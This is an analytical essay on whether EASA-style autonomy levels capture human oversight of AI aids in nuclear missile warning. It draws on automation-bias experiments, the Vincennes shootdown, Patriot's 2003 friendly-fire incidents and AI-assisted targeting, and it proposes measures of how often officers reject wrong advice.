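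*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* grades each robot from 0 to 5 by its highest capability, much as EASA does. Surgeons helped to refine the scale by giving feedback that clarified how the robot and the surgeon divide the work. Warning officers could do the same for nuclear aids, and would probably notice at once if a task description didn't match their job.

A test would need to allow for agreement by luck. Suppose two assessors each grade 100 warning aids, and each puts 80 at 1A and 20 at 1B. If they had assigned those grades at random, they would still agree on about 68 aids:

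0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Now suppose they actually agree on 84. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to express how much of the possible improvement over chance the assessors achieved:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

So 84% agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The figure also doesn't show where the assessors disagree. With these numbers, both choose 1A for 72 aids and 1B for 12, and they split on the other 16. Of the 28 aids that at least one of them puts at 1B, they agree on fewer than half. If most nuclear aids fall at Level 1, as EASA's definitions suggest, assessors could agree on most aids and still often disagree at the one boundary that matters, between 1A and 1B.

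The size of a disagreement also matters. A weighted version of kappa counts a split between 1A and 3B for the filter, which are at opposite ends of Issue 02's scale, more heavily than a split between 1A and 1B, which are one step apart.

Such a test could also show why assessors disagree. Half of them could receive only a description of each aid, while the other half receive the same description with the system's boundary, the high-level task and the main user already fixed. If the second group agreed much more often, most of the disagreement would come from those three choices. If it didn't, the disagreement would come from the wording of EASA's levels, and careful preparation by a ministry would not fix it.

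## Whether people keep the authority the grade gives them

If every assessor agreed that a warning aid was Level 1B, the grade would show that the officer using it has full authority to reject its advice, but not how often officers reject the advice when it is wrong.

Formal authority is the right to decide, while effective authority depends on whose judgement settles the outcome. An officer who confirms every recommendation without forming his own view has almost no effective authority. But constant agreement doesn't prove that he is deferring, since a good officer and a good aid will usually reach the same answer. Deference is easier to detect in cases where the aid is wrong.

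### Measuring effective authority

A simple measure is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject (*W*). An officer who rejected every recommendation would score 100%, so *W* has to be compared with *R*, the share of right recommendations that people reject. If the two are equal, rejections are unrelated to whether the advice is right.

In a hypothetical example, a 1B aid recommends reporting each event as a valid or a false warning. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Officers have full authority, but they reject only 20% of the wrong recommendations, along with 2% of the right ones.

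| Recommendation | Officers accept | Officers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Right (950) | 931 | 19 |
| Wrong (50) | 40 | 10 |

With only two options, rejecting a right recommendation produces an error. The officers end up with 59 errors, 40 that they accepted from the aid and 19 of their own. Had they accepted everything, there would have been 50. If *q* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, officers reduce the number of errors only when:

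*W* × *q* > *R* × (1 − *q*)

With *W* at 20% and *q* at 5%, *R* would have to be below about 1.05%. It is harder for a person to improve on a more accurate aid.

The formula weights all errors equally, but in missile warning some errors are worse than others. Accepting a wrong "valid" could put bomber crews on alert, and accepting a wrong "false" could hide an attack. A ministry would therefore need separate values of *W* and *R* for each kind of recommendation.

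Some aids give people nothing to reject. The filter that deletes unlikely tracks has a *W* of zero by design, because no officer sees what it deleted. For events that an aid fails to flag, the closest equivalent to *W* is the share that people notice by themselves. Psychologists call it an error of omission when people miss such an event, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong prompt. Both are signs of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other evidence.

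### Students who knew the aid could be wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight short flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

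Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so *W* was about 35%. They responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events on which the aid worked properly, so *R* was at most 6%.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. A low *W* is therefore not enough reason to reject an aid. A low *W* matters more in missile warning, where the rare event that the aid gets wrong could be far more important than all the others.

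The students underestimated the aid. On average they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Telling officers an aid's error rate may therefore do little to make them check its instructions.

In a related study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits described their decisions afterwards and tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Officers interviewed after a false alarm might do the same, so a log of which sensor displays they opened would be better evidence of what they checked.

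### Whether more automation makes failures worse

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the view that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves people's performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther.

The claim comes from a 2014 meta-analysis that three of the four defenders worked on. It covered 18 experiments, ranked the systems in each by how much they automated, and correlated the ranks with performance. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work that people had to take back after the automation failed.

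The effect looked stronger in six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for choosing an action, a distinction close to EASA's lowest boundary, between 1A and 1B. In those experiments, the correlation for performance after the aid failed was −0.90. If that result held up, that boundary would mark a change in how well people cope without the aid.

But only two of the six experiments appear to have tested people after a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence. A breakdown also differs from bad advice because people usually know when an aid has stopped working, but an officer may see nothing unusual in a wrong recommendation.

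Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study found no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the trade-off. Their objection is reasonable if the extra automation didn't help with routine work either, because a trade-off requires a benefit.

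In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubted that experimental data can predict human performance in complex ones. A missile-warning center is more like a power plant's control room than a student's desk, which supports their caution. But one simulator study can't show that the effect is absent among experts. A ministry that wanted to know *W* for its own officers would have to measure it, because it couldn't calculate *W* from the AI level using either side's results.

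### Advice on identifying military aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

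Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, however good that answer is, so people switched in a little under half of the disagreements and kept their first answer in the rest. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most.

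The most relevant recent study is Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong on an easier round, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

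These figures suggest a *W* of about 92% for cadets and 82% for the public, far above the 35% among Skitka's students. The order of events may explain part of the gap. Horowitz and Kahn's participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas Skitka's students received the instruction first. But the tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

#### How often people rejected good advice

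Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

Those percentages probably don't measure *R*. Kahn and colleagues say they counted cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals look too large for that. The two groups had 938 people, each with five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. About 2,085 rounds should therefore have included AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the participant, and they report 2,108. If the total includes rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept his answer after seeing that the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

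The same problem would affect *W*, because a participant who was wrong and stayed wrong after the AI agreed would count as having rejected bad advice. The cadets' advantage would probably remain after a correction, because they were more accurate in practice rounds (77% against 52%). Wrong advice would therefore have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to be misled.

The cadets also responded sensibly to information about testing, switching in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public made almost no distinction. West Point's training may explain the difference, but the cadets were volunteers from one country, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

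Neither survey shows how readily people would use a good aid, because the advice in both was right only half the time. On a two-way choice, that is no better than guessing, so participants were no worse off ignoring it.

### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter.

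The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had told the captain it was descending towards the ship and had associated it with a military code. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Fogarty thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read their data.

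Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. That overstates what Aegis did, because it displayed accurate data and left the identification to the crew. But the crew did act against correct information on their screens.

Those displays would be Level 1A by function. The crew had full authority and used it to override accurate data with a mistaken judgement, which is the kind of error that *R* is meant to reveal. A label such as "climbing, probably commercial" might have helped them more than the raw figures. People who want AI in warning centers can fairly cite *Vincennes* as a case where a more assertive aid could have saved lives.

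The mistake happened despite the number of people involved. One officer said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but others had already called it an F-14, and their later reports fitted that label.

### AI-supported targeting in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest recent case of people approving targets with AI support. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and command software. After a month, the total had reached 13,000.

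One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children by O'Connor's count. He writes that several news organisations, citing US officials, have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg based its account on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan's (2026) summary of that account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, also mentions old satellite images and staff cuts. The Pentagon had not released the review's findings by 26 November.

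Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Its denial doesn't necessarily contradict the press reports, because software can process an outdated record as designed and people can still rely too much on the result. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as intended, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

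If Maven proposed targets and officers approved them, its function was Level 1B and the officers had full authority. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one, because many teams worked in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each target's intelligence.

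Staffing matters as well as time. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps had earlier used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than 2,000. Most of the difference may have been clerical staff, but the smaller team also had fewer people who might notice that a building was now a school.

Nobody has published how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, or how many of those rejections were correct, so *W* and *R* for the campaign are unknown. If the press accounts are right, reviewers accepted at least one disastrous target, in Minab, but one case can't show whether they usually caught such mistakes.

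Evidence from earlier use of Maven is also limited. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased when Maven was introduced, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. Other changes in the campaign could have caused the increase. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A nuclear force would lack the opportunity that a conventional force has to examine a strike and correct its methods before the next one.

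### What carries over to nuclear decisions

#### Little time

Horowitz and Kahn's respondents had seconds to decide, and the captain of *Vincennes* had less than four minutes, close to the three minutes Bruce Blair estimated for a missile-warning crew. In the survey, people switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice on the harder rounds, when the picture was less clear and they could have less time. On *Vincennes*, pressure seems to have made the crew trust their expectations over their instruments. Time pressure may therefore push people towards the aid or away from it, depending on what they already believe.

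An officer who expects an attack during a crisis might accept a false alarm he would have questioned a month earlier, while one who has seen only false alarms might dismiss the warning of a real attack.

#### No real events to practise on

Skitka's students saw the aid fail twelve times in little more than an hour, whereas a warning officer might never see a serious failure. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A more reliable aid may therefore leave its users less prepared for its errors.

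Exercises can include wrong recommendations, but it takes a lot of them to establish a high *W*. If officers rejected all 30 wrong recommendations planted in a series of exercises, the ministry could be 95% confident only that they would accept fewer than about one in ten. To lower that limit to one in a hundred, officers would have to reject about 300 without accepting any. Officers who know they are in an exercise may also check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night.

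#### Severe stakes

Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. In a warning center, that caution would help against false alarms but could delay the report of a real attack. Stanislav Petrov reasoned in 1983 that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. That reasoning would have produced both a high *W* and a high *R*.

#### Trained crews

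The West Point results are encouraging, but cadets classifying pictures in a course survey are in a very different situation from officers on duty. Experience hasn't removed the problem in other settings. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms at every level of experience, though the least experienced were affected most. The crew of *Vincennes* had trained for air attack, which may have made an attack easier to imagine than an airliner.

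#### Several people in the chain

Suppose three officers each reject a wrong recommendation one time in five. If their judgements were independent, at least one would object almost half the time:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

If all three read the same summary and react the same way, the figure stays close to 20%. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds. Both members of a pair could see the same aid, and the second member also had arithmetic problems to solve. A nuclear warning conference has more people and more experience, but its members may likewise share one source and have other work to do.

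### Which remedies have worked

#### Instructions and training

Skitka's second experiment also tested several remedies. Some students were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others were told they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. The table gives each group's average result and the *W* calculated from it.

| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | *W* |
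|---|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 | 36% |
| They must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed more than two wrong instructions in six. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. No kind of training helped students notice events that the aid failed to announce, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the published version. If a ministry ordered officers to check in order to meet EASA's objective on over-reliance, it would be using a remedy that made no reliable difference in this experiment.

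Holding people accountable may not work either. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

#### Explanations

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues summarise, found that the best designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand a lot of effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation can also repeat the model's mistake. A classifier that has misclassified sunlight as a missile exhaust may highlight the bright spot as the reason, and the officer may take the visible bright spot as confirmation.

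#### Delay, or answering first

People follow wrong advice for different reasons. Some don't check it, some see contrary evidence and discount it, and some look at that evidence without taking it in. A forced delay gives the first group time to check but may do little for the other two.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people liked them less.

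In missile warning, a thirty-second delay would use up a sixth of the three minutes. Having the officer record a judgement while the software is still working would take less time. The ministry could also see who changed their mind and in which direction, and use this to calculate *W* and *R* from exercises. The method suits a 1B recommendation better than a 1A alert, because an officer can't judge an event before the alert makes him aware of it.

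#### Independent evidence

Skitka's students could check the aid at any time against independent gauges on the same screen, which they knew were always accurate, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Adding a radar display beside an AI recommendation may therefore achieve very little.

In the false alarm of June 1980, by contrast, the false missile counts never reached NORAD's screen, so its crew could report what the sensors showed without first having to disbelieve a display. A ministry could do the same by giving the raw sensor data to an officer who can't see the aid's output, and taking the officer's answer before anyone compares it with the aid's. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, and the officer would sometimes be wrong when the aid was right. The ministry would need to decide in advance how to handle disagreements between them,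 because holding back every disputed warning would also hold back some real ones.

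## How upgrades, mode changes and linked aids alter the grade

An AI level applies to one version of an aid, in one mode, with particular equipment feeding it. The same is true of results from exercises that measure how often officers reject bad advice. After an assessor has graded the aid, engineers can change its software, operators can switch it to a more automatic setting, and a ministry can connect it to other aids.

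### What a static grade catches

Suppose a warning aid can sort tracks, draft a report, and send the report without waiting for approval. All three tasks are in its allocation scheme, the set of tasks it could take on. Its allocation pattern, the set of tasks it has at a given moment, might include only sorting on a quiet night but all three tasks during a large attack.

EASA grades a system at its full capability, so this aid is at least Level 2A even on the quiet night. A contractor therefore can't get a 1A grade by delivering the aid with automatic sending switched off, and the ministry knows at purchase how much the software could later do.

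The level doesn't show how the ministry uses the aid. A warning center that lets the aid send every report and one that has never turned that function on would both have a 2A system. The aid can also gain functions without changing level. If the ministry added automatic calls to other command posts, the aid could still be 2A, because the function for sending reports had already made it 2A.

Users also rearrange the work themselves. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) had six working air traffic controllers share a simulated airspace with automation, with the controller and the software each having full authority over different flights. Almost all the controllers departed from the initial division of flights, partly because the automation had limited abilities and gave them little feedback. An exploratory study of six people can't show how common this is,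 but the result means that a pattern in a concept of operations is a prediction about what users will do.

### Upgrades

Suppose a ministry buys a display that sorts tracks and scores each one. It is Level 1A. Over several years, the ministry makes the following changes in order.

| Change after approval | Does the trained model change? | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the model for a new satellite | Yes | 1A |
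| The display shows "high confidence", the officer's own reporting category, in place of 0.93 | No | 1B |
| The display fills in the officer's report for him to confirm | No | 1B |
| The software sends the report once he confirms it | No | 1B or 2A |
| A new standing order tells bomber crews to start their engines after any "high" report | No | Same as before |

Retraining could change the score of every track the officer sees without changing the AI level. Replacing a number with a phrase raises that level. The standing order involves no software, but it makes a wrong "high" more dangerous, so the assurance level may need to rise even though the AI level doesn't.

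#### EASA's safeguards

EASA's guidance covers only models that developers have "frozen" by the time of approval, so that the models can't keep learning in service. Freezing prevents a model from drifting without anyone deciding to change it, but it doesn't prevent the other four changes in the table, because those leave the model as it was.

Change control covers more of the changes in the table. Under objective CM-01, the applicant has to identify each version, control changes to it and be able to reproduce earlier ones. That would leave a record of each software change, but someone would still have to notice that the new wording had moved the display from 1A to 1B. EASA acknowledges that changes to an approved AI design may need new classification criteria, which leaves open when a change should prompt a new AI level. A ministry could set its own rule, such as regrading an aid whenever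 its output has new wording, a new recipient or a new automatic next step.

A process that covers only equipment would probably miss the standing order. European air traffic rules also count procedures and people as part of the system, and the provider needs the authority's approval for the complete change. A warning center that followed this model would have to submit the standing order for approval as well.

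EASA also expects safety assessment to continue after approval. Under SA-02 and SA-03, the applicant decides what data to record and sets the measures, thresholds and review periods in advance. The organisation then looks for declining performance and for design assumptions that no longer hold, for example because sensor data has stopped resembling the training data. These checks could miss a change in who effectively decides, because an aid's performance figures would improve if it became more accurate, even if officers had stopped looking at the sensors. The ministry would also need to track officers' rejections of the aid's output.

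When an applicant builds on an off-the-shelf general-purpose model, objective RU-03 calls for an analysis of its unused functions and preparations to deactivate them. Unused functions are harder to remove from a language model than from conventional software, because a model that summarises sensor reports can usually also answer "What should I do?" If the developer can't reliably block that question, the aid has 1B capability from the day it arrives, regardless of its stated purpose.

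#### Who would check a secret system

In civil aviation, the manufacturer carries out these checks and EASA can refuse approval. In a secret nuclear program, the office that pays for the upgrade may also decide whether it is acceptable, on behalf of commanders who want it soon. EASA wants outside parties to be able to audit safety-related AI systems. Secrecy doesn't rule that out, since Congress's auditors examined NORAD's warning computers in 1981. But unlike EASA, those auditors could only make recommendations.

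The history of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, suggests that the power to refuse an upgrade matters as much as the ability to find faults. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that in a series of operational tests the system's automatic logic sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers didn't fully correct this in later software upgrades, and crew training didn't cover it. The Army testers' findings apparently didn't stop the next version from going into service.

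### Patriot's automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

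When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off. Upgrades from 1988 onwards let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army came out of that war with great confidence in it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Pentagon then invested $3 billion in improving Patriot against ballistic missiles, although its designers had built it to defend against aircraft.

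An assessor can apply EASA's levels to Patriot only by function. Semi-automatic mode is 2A, because the system carries out an engagement that a person has approved. Automatic mode is harder to classify. An operator can halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight, which suggests Level 2, but Hawley found few points at which operators could influence the automatic logic. An assessor in doubt would choose 3A.

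The highest-level rule would therefore have put the whole system at 3A both in 1984, when crews were supposed to leave automatic mode off, and in 2003, when they relied on it. That grade would have drawn attention to the dangerous mode 19 years before the accidents, but it would not have reflected the Army's change of practice. Hawley writes that this change came "by degrees" as upgrades added more automation, while training and procedures lagged behind.

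#### Two friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, including these two.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But it also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas the campaign involved nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board thought they might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even at one misclassification per million observations,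 two million observations would produce two errors on average.

Besides the mode, the Defense Science Board blamed the radio equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, which "performed very poorly", and weak communication between air defence systems. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to restore a human check without giving up automatic mode. They had units keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The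 interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the launchers. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The standby procedure had given people the task of readying the launchers, which now also served as permission to fire. The concept of operations might have exposed this, because EASA asks applicants to write out the sequence of actions in each scenario. The AI level would not have, since it was the same whether the launchers were ready or on standby.

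The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This gave people more control, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley later described the Army as slowly backing away from fully automatic operation. He also reported in 2017 that tests of Patriot's software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

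#### A heavy-attack setting for warning

A nuclear warning aid could have a similar setting. Suppose an officer normally approves each report, but when the aid detects more than fifty missiles at once, it sends each report unless he stops it within ten seconds. Under EASA's rule, the aid would take the grade of its more automatic setting, which is at least 2A. Switching settings would not by itself make the aid 2B, because the designers fixed the trigger in advance.

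A fault could set off that trigger as easily as an attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip made Strategic Air Command's display falsely show 2,020 missiles. An aid that received such a count would stop requiring the officer's approval just when he most needed to check the sensors.

Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large missile attack, because people approving every shot could be overwhelmed. That argument is weaker for warning, because an officer can describe a thousand missiles in one report, whereas each interceptor needs its own firing decision. If a ministry still wanted the setting, it could at least have the aid show its current mode on every screen and in every report, so that recipients would know whether a person had approved the message.

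### Three aids in a chain

A grade can be misleading even without an upgrade or a mode change. Suppose a ministry connects three aids of the kinds graded earlier. The warning officer can open the sensor data, but everyone else sees only the output of the previous step.

| Aid | User | What the user sees | Level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning classifier | Warning officer | Labelled tracks and, if he opens it, the sensor data | 1A |
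| Assessment aid | NORAD's commander | A suggested confidence, based on the labels the officer accepted | 1B |
| Option ranker | Planner at Strategic Command | A few ranked options, based on the assessment the commander accepted | 1B |

The highest-level rule makes the whole chain 1B. All three users keep full authority, and so does the president, who receives the options.

#### How certainty grows along the chain

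The following numbers are illustrative. The classifier estimates a 0.92 probability that a group of tracks is missiles and labels them "missile". The officer accepts the label, and only the label goes to the next aid. This assessment aid treats the label as fact and estimates a 0.95 probability that missiles flying in this pattern are an attack rather than a test. Its instructions define "high confidence" as anything above 0.9, so it suggests "high confidence" and the commander agrees.

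If the tracks aren't missiles, there is no missile attack. The probability of an attack is therefore:

0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87

That is below 0.9, so the commander should have seen "medium". The option ranker then receives "high" and might drop options intended for uncertain warnings. This error can occur even if both probability estimates are accurate, because the classifier's uncertainty is lost at the handover.

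Sending the 0.92 along with the label would fix this calculation, but it would not help if the score itself was wrong because the classifier had mistaken sunlight for rocket exhaust. The later aids have no other evidence to correct the score. The planner might even count "missile" and "attack, high confidence" as two findings that support each other, although both come from the same sensor reading.

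#### Why the level stays at 1B

The commander and the planner have full authority because the commander can reject "high" and the planner can reject the ranking. The level doesn't depend on whether they have anything to check those outputs against. It also doesn't depend on how many aids are linked, so ten 1B aids in series are still 1B.

Some of EASA's other guidance is closer to the problem. EASA warns that replacing one of two people with an AI system can weaken cross-checking, and wants procedures reviewed so that the pair is at least as effective as before. In this chain, though, the commander and the planner are both still at their posts but no longer have separate evidence. EASA also wants developers to check that components that must be independent make uncorrelated errors. That would help if the ministry's safety assessment relied on the commander to catch the classifier's mistakes,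 because an assessor could then ask how he would do it.

EASA's September 2026 test for whether a tool needs qualification fits the chain better because it depends on whether someone independently verifies the output, which neither the commander nor the planner can do.

Upgrading one part of a chain can make another part less reliable. Suppose engineers retrain the classifier and it begins to label more doubtful tracks as missiles. The assessment aid keeps its grade and test results because it has not changed, but its developers tested it on labels from the old classifier. Its suggestions could therefore become less reliable.

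Connecting systems can be useful. The Defense Science Board complained that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" and wanted better links to other air defence systems. A link would provide another check on the classifier if it gave the commander direct radar data, but not if it gave him only the classifier's conclusion.

### Grading the chain as one system

A defender of EASA's method could reply that the assessor has drawn the boundary too narrowly and described the task at too low a level. If the ministry treated the chain as one system whose task was to advise the president on responding to a possible attack, it would see the missing checks.

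The applicant would have to list every user, trace which functions feed into others, and describe how the work proceeds in normal and degraded conditions. From those documents, an assessor would learn that only the warning officer can access the sensor data. The assessor might then refuse to treat the commander's agreement as an independent safeguard, which could raise the classifier's assurance level.

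The AI level, however, would remain 1B, because the broader task is still to support a choice and the president keeps full authority to make it. The chain has made several selections before he sees anything, but leaving out options doesn't raise a 1B grade. Adding automatic transmission of orders would raise the chain to 2A, for reasons unrelated to the missing checks.

Suppose the ministry built a second chain with the same three aids, but gave the commander his own radar feed and the planner a separate intelligence report. Both chains would be graded 1B, even though the second would be much better protected against a classifier error.

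Assessing the three aids as one system could also be difficult in practice. Different commands might buy them from different contractors, years apart, each with its own concept of operations. Connecting them could look like a minor change of data format, and there might be no single office responsible for the result. A joint assessment would be expensive, because a change to any aid could reopen the assessment of all three. A ministry that found this too slow might leave the aids formally separate, and their combined effect would again go unassessed.

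An easier measure would be to publish, beside the level, the evidence each user can see that has not already passed through another aid. For the original chain, the warning officer's entry would list satellite and radar data, and the commander's and planner's entries would be blank.
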